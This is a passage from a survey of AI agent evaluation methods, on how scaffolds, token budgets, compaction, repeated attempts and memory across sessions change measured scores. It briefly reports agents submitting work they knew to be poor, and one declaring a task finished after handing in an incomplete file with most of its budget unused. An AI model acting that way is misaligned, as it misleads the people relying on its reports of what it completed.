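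On this benchmark, at least, newer models need much less help, which fits Barnett and Thiergart's guess that future systems would depend less on scaffolds. But the models may instead have memorized the repairs, in which case they wouldn't need much of a scaffold to reproduce them. The bugs are old and public, and Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that contamination, meaning that models saw the answers in training, had become difficult to rule out.

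### The GAIA study

Pimpale and colleagues compared their own scaffold with one built by someone else. In 2026, Starace ran a controlled comparison of three scaffolds with preregistered hypotheses. It used GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from its second level, three times each in every scaffold. Of the 6,255 runs, 5,907 finished.

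These are the percentages of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out runs that a software defect cut short:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus 4.7's score rises from 56% to 84% in the headline result, but the size of this 28-point gap depends on how one counts 314 failed runs. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's software library did not recognise, which ended those runs. All of them used Claude models in the two scaffolds with planners. If one counts them as wrong answers, Opus 4.7 scores 70% with planner-actor-rater and the gap is 14 points.

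The true gap probably lies between 14 and 28 points, because neither way of treating the crashes is quite fair. Counting them as failures penalizes the scaffold for a fault in Anthropic's service. But leaving them out may overstate how well the scaffolds with planners perform, because the crashes happened after the software had trimmed earlier web links from the model's context. This trimming happens in long runs, which are probably more common on hard questions.

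A more serious problem is that the ReAct baseline had different tools. With ReAct, the model had to operate a web browser page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the tools and the arrangement of roles together. Opus 4.7's scores on the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools, differ by only 1.3 points, or 4.3 if the crashes count as wrong. Most of the model's large gap between ReAct and the other scaffolds may therefore come from the search tool.

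The arrangement of roles seems to matter for some models. With the same tools, Haiku 4.5 did 26 points better in planner-actor-rater than in planner-then-executor, or 20 points better if the crashes are counted as wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did 11 points better in planner-then-executor. These two differences are smaller than the headline result, but they are better evidence about scaffold design.

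Starace had also planned to test the models with their reasoning mode on, but ran them all with it off because the cost was hard to predict. This keeps the comparison even, but a written plan may replace some of the reasoning that a model would do anyway with the mode on, so the gaps could be narrower for models as people normally use them.

One of the registered predictions was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 1, the elicitation gap did shrink as the Claude models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder Level 2 questions, the prediction failed, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace concludes that the gap will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

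The tools may again partly explain the failure. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the Level 2 gap is 26.2 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, which is the predicted order. Three models from one company are too few to establish a rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-point gap doesn't fit the pattern. But the study gives better evidence that strong models benefit from good tools than that they need their work divided into roles.

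### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR reports a system's capability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It takes most of its measurements with the scaffolds ReAct or Triframe, neither of which it has optimised for one company's models. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their commercial programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. Critics therefore complain that METR understates what the best systems can do. Some add that much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came from these products rather than the models inside them.

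In February 2026, METR compared its own scaffolds with two commercial products. It had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it measured them again with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Preliminary results suggested that METR had originally used the better of its two scaffolds for each model, so each commercial product was compared with METR's stronger option.

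Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. To make a bootstrap sample, a researcher redraws results at random from those already collected, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates both time horizons. Repeating this many times shows how easily a slightly different set of results could have changed which scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code and ReAct each led in about half the samples, so the comparison favours neither. Triframe led Codex in roughly six samples out of seven, which favours METR's scaffold but isn't statistically significant.

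The percentages don't show how large the differences are. Claude Code could win half of the draws because the two scaffolds are equally good, or because the test is too noisy to separate them. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" to the time horizons of these two models.

METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end, so a larger budget might have helped. But when METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR is less sure about GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may be much better at using Codex. It left GPT-5-Codex out to keep the comparison with Triframe direct, and doubts that including it would more than double the time horizon. Even a much smaller improvement would matter to anyone choosing a product.

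The main caveat is that METR's tasks run with no user present, whereas a programmer working with Claude Code or Codex usually checks the work and answers questions. GPT-5 ended many runs by writing a short report to a nonexistent user and offering to do more. In one run, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its four-step plan that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway, when a programmer would probably have asked for another attempt.

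METR's result is therefore good evidence against the claim that its scaffolds hold models back on unattended tasks. It is much weaker evidence about how programmers find working with Claude Code or Codex. Several critics who had written that METR never tested these products have since corrected themselves, though one still found the result surprising.

Results for newer models are similar. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their makers' scaffolds (Claude Code and Codex, respectively) and in four others, on three sets of tasks. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two of the sets, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on the third it trailed OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, by 7.9 points. Codex was not the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra on any of the sets.

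### Whether the better model stays ahead

A scaffold that suits some models better than others could change which model comes first. Starace cites Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) as evidence that rankings remain stable when the scaffold changes, while absolute scores do not. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, but its research question is slightly different.

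Ndzomga wanted to make benchmarks cheaper by running only some of their tasks. In the most relevant test, Ndzomga chose tasks using results from every scaffold but one, then used those tasks to predict the full benchmark scores of systems with the remaining scaffold. The predictions put about 90% of pairs of systems in the right order, but they were less reliable for the scores themselves. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, they fell from 0.90 when Ndzomga held out one system at a time to 0.65 when a whole scaffold was held out. On one benchmark the measure was negative, which is worse than guessing the average score for every system.

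In Ndzomga's results, the ranking of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, stays stable when the systems run fewer tasks. Ndzomga did not check whether a model that beats another in one scaffold also beats it in a different scaffold.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did check, partly with data from the same public leaderboard. They divided the variation in results into separate sources and calculated how well two scaffolds agree about the order of models:

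R = (V(model) + V(task)/n) / (V(model) + V(task)/n + V(fit) + V(noise)/n)

Here n is the number of tasks. V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models, V(task) is the variance from models being good at particular tasks, V(fit) is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and V(noise) is the remaining variance. R is near 1 if the scaffolds agree and near 0 if they don't. As n grows, the terms divided by n disappear and R approaches V(model) / (V(model) + V(fit)), so a longer benchmark can't remove the disagreement between scaffolds that comes from V(fit).

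R ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Both estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Rankings of model and scaffold together had a reliability of at least 0.93 on all nine benchmarks, while the reliability of rankings of models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Ndzomga's stable rankings are compatible with Hardy and colleagues' unstable ones because Ndzomga ranked systems, while Hardy and colleagues ranked models.

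Li and colleagues report the clearest case of two models changing rank when the scaffold changed. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In Pi, Opus 5 solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. Each model attempted each task only once in each scaffold, so differences of a few tasks could be luck, but a swing this large probably isn't.

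*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in up to five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. A model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds typically differed by 8.3 points, while the best and worst models in the same scaffold typically differed by 47.9 points. The scaffold can therefore largely be ignored when choosing between a strong model and a weak one.

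Among the five highest-scoring models, however, the typical difference was 9.6 points between scaffolds and 7.9 between models. Koc and colleagues picked those five by their scores, so the difference between models was almost bound to be small. Some of the difference between scaffolds is noise, since chance alone would separate the best of five scores from the worst. Even so, these models' rankings attract the most attention, and their order could easily change with the scaffold. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds in the study, but it finished third on average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

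### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. A scaffold cannot add much to a score that is already near 100%. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired set of 642 programming tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95% and 98% of the tasks in every scaffold, and their scores varied across scaffolds by 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively. The score of Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied by 7.5 points. GAIA left more room for improvement. Its questions also depend on finding information on the web, so the choice between a browser and a search tool could affect many answers, whereas most programming tasks need only a command line.

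A scaffold can change how many tokens a model uses even when it hardly changes the score. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. The more expensive scaffold doesn't always score higher. In Li and colleagues' runs on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60% in Pi at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94.

The quality of the baseline matters too, and studies use different versions of ReAct. Starace used the default version from a public collection of tests, with its page-by-page browser, while METR used a version from its own test system. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for a third version, which comes with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. That version scored lowest of four scaffolds for all three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with it and 73% with a scaffold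 built on the model's ordinary format for calling tools. But the test had only 15 tasks, and when the researchers repeated the 73% run without changing anything, they got 87%, so chance could account for much of the 20-point gap.

So a large gap may only reflect a poor baseline. An evaluator who uses a default scaffold without checking it could badly understate a system's capability, as Starace's results for Opus 4.7 suggest. But a simple, well-tested loop may already provide most of the benefit a scaffold can add, and METR's comparison suggests that its own loop did so for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

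Finally, developers now train models to work in particular scaffolds, which makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. In Koc and colleagues' results, all five OpenAI models scored lowest in Claude Code, which is made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra scored 55% in Claude Code and between 62% and 65% in the other four scaffolds. Training is a plausible reason, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of other differences between the scaffolds.

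Li and colleagues describe more direct evidence from two other teams. One team found that agents trained in a minimal scaffold got sharply worse when their tools changed. The other built Polar, a system for training a model inside an existing scaffold. Training raised one model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own developer. If the training had mainly taught the model to program, its score in Qwen Code would probably have risen more. More likely, the model had already learned to work in Qwen Code and still had to learn Codex, in which case its low initial score in Codex understated how well it could program.

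## What a larger budget for a single attempt adds

An evaluator who supplies good tools can still understate a system's capability by stopping it too early. If the budget runs out while the system is trying to reproduce the shop's double charge, the attempt scores zero, just as it would if the system had never understood the fault.

Agents use up tokens quickly because the scaffold usually resends the whole context window to the model at every step. With 60,000 tokens in the window, 100 steps use about 6 million, even if the model writes only a few hundred per step.

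Budgets vary widely between tests. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many software benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 per task. One run on MirrorCode, which asks models to rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Comparisons with humans can also involve unequal time limits. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by the METR researcher joelbkr, describes a test of replicating research papers on which people with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.

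### Compaction, resubmission and restarts

A long attempt soon outgrows the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the session so far and the scaffold replaces the older text with the summary. In *CompactionRL* (2026), compaction happens whenever the remaining space falls below a threshold. Changing only the model that wrote the summaries greatly changed how many tasks the agent completed.

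Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how well an agent performs when it continues from a summary. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted a successful run of each partway through. A model then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent carried on from the summary. Across 12 summarising models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. With the best, Claude Opus 5, it finished 68.5%. Compaction probably lowers the success rate less in ordinary use, because in this test the agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed.

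The loss depended on where the agent's progress was stored. When the interruption came three quarters of the way through instead of one quarter, success on programming tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, but success on web searches fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. Edited files survive compaction, but the evidence from a search exists mainly in the history. In the shop, the system would keep its edit to the tax file but might lose the record that it had already ruled out the discount codes. Agents that lost this information often repeated work until they ran out of actions. Agents tended to stop too soon when a guess was recorded as fact in the summary.

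A larger budget also lets the system submit an answer, then revise it or try another approach and submit again. The evaluator may tell the system whether each answer is correct, or only confirm that it was received.

An evaluator can use the same budget for one long attempt or several short ones that each start afresh. Starting afresh frees the system from an early mistake, but it can no longer build on what it has already found out. If each short attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Someone still has to recognise which one succeeded. That is easy on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, because agents can usually see their scores as they work. On these problems, joelbkr notes, a single attempt typically levels off, but a scaffold that runs many short attempts and keeps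 the best continues to improve.

### The AI Security Institute's study

In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a study of how much these techniques raise scores. The study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in its main experiment.

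The models attempted five benchmarks. They had tools for TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (programming tasks) and FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems). They had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam, which contains specialist questions from many fields, or for HealthBench, which scores answers about health against criteria written by doctors.

Every model ran in the same simple ReAct-style scaffold, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The scaffold compacted the context once the context passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but an attempt ended early if a separate judge model found that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent.

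Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without. The feedback was whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and attempts with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other attempts, the model received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer.

McFadyen and colleagues also used existing results from two cybersecurity tests, in which models received feedback and budgets of up to 50 or 100 million tokens. One has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The study covers 12 models, but none of its seven benchmarks has results for all of them.

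The main measure is a cumulative success curve. For attempt i, let sᵢ be 1 if any of its submissions is correct and 0 otherwise, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it has used when it first submits a correct answer. (On HealthBench, sᵢ is the attempt's best score.) Then, for a budget of t tokens and N attempts,

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = [S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)] / N

S(t) is the share of attempts that have produced a correct answer within t tokens. Suppose a system makes four attempts to repair the shop's fault. The first three submit a correct repair after 0.5 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens respectively, and the fourth never does. Then S is 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens would report a 25% success rate.

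If the second attempt replaces its correct repair with a wrong one at 4 million tokens, S(5 million) is still 50%, because an attempt counts as a success once it has produced a correct repair. The curve can therefore never fall, even if further work makes the final answers worse.

Taking the 25% figure from a longer run also assumes that the system would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. METR (2026) warns that this may be false, since someone who expects to have a week plans differently from someone who expects to have a day. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

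### Gains over the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at the budgets that published evaluations typically use with success at their own limits. Where typical budgets vary, the comparison starts from the largest. The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
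| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable. The study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is less than one and a half problems. These problems are public, so the newer models may also have seen some of them in training.

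The table shows only a small gain for TerminalBench, but its budget grew by a factor of just 1.4, compared with 78 for Humanity's Last Exam. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is about 12 points for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. The TerminalBench estimate comes from a narrow range of budgets, but all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The starting budget for TerminalBench was also large. It corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest for any task, while the median limit is 15 minutes, so an evaluator who used a smaller budget could miss far more than one point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

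On HealthBench, scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens for all six models. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose considerably even though it has no such check built in, partly because the evaluator supplied one in the form of feedback. The gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

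A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. In the runs without feedback, over 90% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A different scaffold might have used the remaining tokens better. But some failures come from neither a lack of budget nor a poor scaffold. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many runs hit a limit of 5 million tokens, and lifting it helped some agents substantially, but another agent handed in an incomplete file and declared the task finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

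The cybersecurity results give the strongest evidence that ordinary budgets are too small. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only with more than 10 million. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

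A single attempt with a larger budget is affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an earlier test with a limit of 50 million tokens, in which attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. A reliable estimate also requires many tasks and repeated attempts, which adds to the total cost.

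### How a fixed budget can hide progress

If newer models make better use of long attempts, tests with a budget that was adequate for older models will understate the newer models' capability by more. In AISI's cybersecurity estimates, the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in time horizons for models released over the previous year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

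McFadyen and colleagues examined where newer models had improved, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Newer models solved more of the tasks in at least two attempts on all six remaining benchmarks. They solved those tasks more consistently on five benchmarks and used fewer tokens to do so on four. Most of the progress therefore came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, which is easy to miss with a small budget.

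It is less clear whether newer models gain more from each increase in budget. The researchers compared the models' release dates with how steeply their curves rose after the first successes, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 for FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 for the other three benchmarks. With only six models, a correlation of 0.60 could easily be due to chance. The claim that fixed budgets increasingly understate progress is therefore well supported for cybersecurity and plausible for mathematics and command-line work, but there is little sign of it on the other benchmarks.

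The budget can also change which system comes first. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on improving published computer-science research code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest, although DeepSeek's lead depends on how its tokens are priced. The comparison also puts agents that pace themselves at a disadvantage, because Mang and colleagues ran each task once with a five-hour limit and, at each smaller budget, counted any unfinished run as having no final submission.

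### Finding an answer and recognising it

Some of the extra points in the AISI study come from help that users rarely have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission raised success by 25.2 points with feedback but only 9.3 without. Someone who asks an AI system such a question usually doesn't have the answer, so nobody can tell the system to keep trying. With feedback, the system doesn't have to recognise a wrong answer itself, which is part of the task. McFadyen and colleagues accept that feedback is most realistic where a check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. The shop's automated tests are such a check, but the system could pass them all and still charge someone twice in a case the tests don't cover.

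Removing the feedback only partly solves the problem, because the score still counts any correct submission. A model that gives ten different answers, one of them right, gets full credit even if it can't tell which one is right. In a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback, the researchers scored only the first or the last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it. This result can hold only when the last submission is scored, because later submissions had added 12.7 points to the first submission's score.

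The same scoring rule inflates the scores of multiple short attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any succeeded, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the average gain was only 3 to 6 points. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

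Other studies have measured how much of this gain remains when nobody has the answer key:

- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) increased GPT-5.4-mini's attempts per task from 5 to 20. The best attempt, chosen with the answer key, improved by 4.5 points on one measure and 5.3 on another. The attempt that the model itself chose improved by less than 2 on either.
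- In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, choosing the best of three runs with the answer key added 4.5 points. Combining the runs by consensus or majority vote changed the score by −0.2 and 0.5 points, at three times the cost.
- *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a mathematics contest in which at least one of 20 attempts by an open-weight model was correct on about 45.5 of 50 problems. The best score from a majority vote among eight attempts was 42. Some of that gap comes from the larger number of attempts, but in some cases a more common wrong answer outvoted the right one.

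A model can often find a correct answer without being able to tell that it is the correct one. A score that counts any correct submission measures whether the model can find the answer, but a user who needs one dependable answer also needs the model to identify it. This matters less in cybersecurity, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked. Counting any success is therefore a reasonable way to estimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

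McFadyen and colleagues reply that their results are a conservative lower bound. They used one simple scaffold and general techniques, without benchmark-specific prompts or verifier-guided search, so more elaborate methods might well score higher. Their findings about long and parallel attempts also held when they scored only the first or last submission. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

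This is a good answer to the suspicion that the researchers tuned their set-up to produce high scores. But the headline figures are a lower bound on a system's ability to find a correct answer, not on how often it will deliver one unaided. Mang and colleagues avoid this problem by making each agent name one submission as final. The agent can see a development score for every patch it submits, much as a researcher could, but the result depends on how the chosen patch performs on a separate set of tests.

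### Reporting a curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance as a function of the computation a system uses, and state how many submissions they allowed, what feedback they gave and how they divided the budget between long and short attempts. They also recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide shared range. Noam Brown also proposed reporting curves instead of single numbers, for safety tests as well as benchmarks, in his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*.

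Published results often leave out the limits a model was tested under. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 earlier sources for results on these benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not say how many submissions a model could make. When the token limit isn't stated, a reader cannot tell whether a system failed because the task was too hard or because it ran out of tokens.

A curve shows whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, the score is a lower bound on what the same set-up would reach with more tokens. METR points out that a single number is probably enough if the curve had been flat for some time. Large budgets are expensive, so AISI is trying to forecast performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks.

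A curve that credits any correct submission still doesn't show which correct answers the system later discarded. Evaluators could plot a second curve that scores only the answer the system would have delivered at each budget. In the shop example, the first curve would be at 50% at 5 million tokens and the second at 25%, because one of the two successful attempts had already replaced its correct repair with a wrong one.

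## What memory across sessions adds or takes away

A system that resets after each task has to find the right files and test commands again for every new fault in the shop's code, however large its token budget. To measure the effect of memory, researchers run the same system through the same series of tasks with its memory kept, then with it wiped before every task, and compare the scores.

### Five kinds of memory

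The simplest kind of memory is the full history. The scaffold keeps every earlier task, command and result in the context window and adds each new task at the end. Nothing is lost until the window is full, but the model has to pick out what matters from more and more text, and each step takes more compute than the last. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that models can also become much less accurate with long contexts well before the window is full.

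A notepad is text that the model itself edits. The scaffold gives the model the whole notepad at the start of each step. Notes are much shorter than a full history, but the model has to predict what will matter before it receives the next task.

A retrieval store keeps records in a separate database, so it can grow without filling the context window. Software such as Mem0 extracts statements worth saving after each step, then searches for the ones closest in meaning to the current task and adds them to the window. But a useful record is left out if others rank above it in the search, which can easily happen when two faults have the same cause but very different descriptions.

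An evolving playbook stores general methods and lessons instead of records of individual tasks. A model revises it after each task, and a revision may leave out the conditions under which a lesson was true.

Finally, developers can train the model further on its own experience, which changes its weights. The model can then use what it learned without looking anything up. But training is expensive, and a single bad lesson is hard to find and remove. New training can also damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

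### Why ordinary benchmarks show no benefit

Benchmark designers usually choose varied, independent tasks, so finishing 200 of them teaches a system little that helps with the next. Giving it a memory of those 200 then mostly tests whether old material distracts it. Even a system that learns very well would probably show no benefit, or a small loss.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore built tasks in which experience should help. Each is a series of problems with a hidden structure in common. The structure is specific to the series, so that a strong model cannot already know it from training, and earlier problems give clues to it. Experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that someone with a memory would do better. There are six:

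- **Database questions.** The system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure column names, in which electronics prices are in cents and other prices in dollars. Halfway through, a migration changes some of the tables. Correct answers earn more if they take fewer exploratory queries.
- **Radio monitoring.** The system reads 90 scans of a radio band and reports every transmitter, including those that are silent at the time.
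- **Sales forecasting.** The system makes 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer with three stores, and each time sees only one store's sales for the past year.
- **Software repair.** The system fixes 19 faults in two open-source projects and earns more for using fewer steps.
- **Poker.** The system plays 120 hands against opponents with three fixed, exploitable styles.
- **Epidemiology.** The system estimates survival from an invented disease in 36 groups of patients, using data from five studies that each enrolled a biased sample.

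The software faults come from SWE-bench, so an existing benchmark can sometimes supply suitable material. But Asawa and colleagues had to pick out series of recent faults from the same project.

### The gain formula and the main results

Let r(stateful) be a system's average reward when it keeps its memory, r(stateless) its average reward on the same problems without memory, and r(max) the highest average reward the task allows. The normalized gain is

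gain = (r(stateful) − r(stateless)) / (r(max) − r(stateless))

Suppose a system scores 0.45 without memory and 0.60 with it, and the maximum is 1. Memory added 0.15 out of a possible 0.55, so the gain is about 0.27. If memory lowered the score to 0.30, the gain would be about −0.27. Dividing by the possible improvement keeps tasks with high starting scores from counting for too little, but the gain then doesn't show how many points memory added. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is also 0.15, but its gain is 0.75.

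Asawa and colleagues tested 12 pairs of memory system and model. They did not test changes to the weights. These are the normalized gains in percent, averaged over the six tasks:

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 (retrieval) | ACE (playbook) | Maker's coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | – | – | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | – | – | – | – |
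| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – | – | – |

The coding agents are Claude Code and Codex, which keep one continuous conversation and compact it as it grows.

All 12 averages are positive, and the highest is for plain full history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history outperforms systems built specially to manage memory. The advantage is less clear when the systems are compared on the same model. Mem0 equalled full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by less than the margin of error. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, full history and Claude Code have the same average gain with Sonnet 4.6. A safer conclusion is that none of the more elaborate systems clearly beat full history, and that some cost much more. With GPT-5.4, a full run cost about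 $63 with ACE and $18 with full history.

### Large gains on some tasks and losses on others

The best system's results varied widely by task. Its normalized gain, calculated from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report, was 71% on sales forecasting, 25% on database questions, 24% on radio monitoring, 23% on software repair, 7% on epidemiology and 3% on poker. Sales forecasting therefore accounts for nearly half of the 25.4% average. In that task, the retailer's old data disappears each year but the system's working folder remains, so a system with memory can save past sales figures and even fitted forecasting models. Much of the gain may come simply from having more data.

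Asawa and colleagues describe the gain on software repair, poker and epidemiology as minimal. That slightly understates the best system's gain on software repair, but across all 12 systems, memory brought no dependable benefit on these three tasks. It lowered the average reward in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task, all on these three.

The largest drop was in poker. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with a notepad. The opponent changed style several times, so notes on how to beat one style may have misled the model about the next.

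Two excerpts from the agents' runs show how stored experience can mislead them. In sales forecasting, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and made its five-year forecast flat. After its overall score dipped slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year. It had treated each year's small error as a lesson and overlooked the long-run trend.

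In an epidemiology task, an agent had useful notes from earlier studies when it reached its fifteenth dataset. The notes should have helped, because the new data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 groups. But the agent did not use them. It decided that those groups belonged to some other study, gave all 28 the same estimate and earned almost nothing.

### Memories that get worse as a model rewrites them

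Each time a model rewrites its notepad or playbook, it can introduce errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that such memories often help at first and then deteriorate. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent completed 20% of its purchases without memory and 64% with lessons distilled from 8 earlier episodes, but with lessons from 128 episodes, completion fell back to 20%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below the score without memory.

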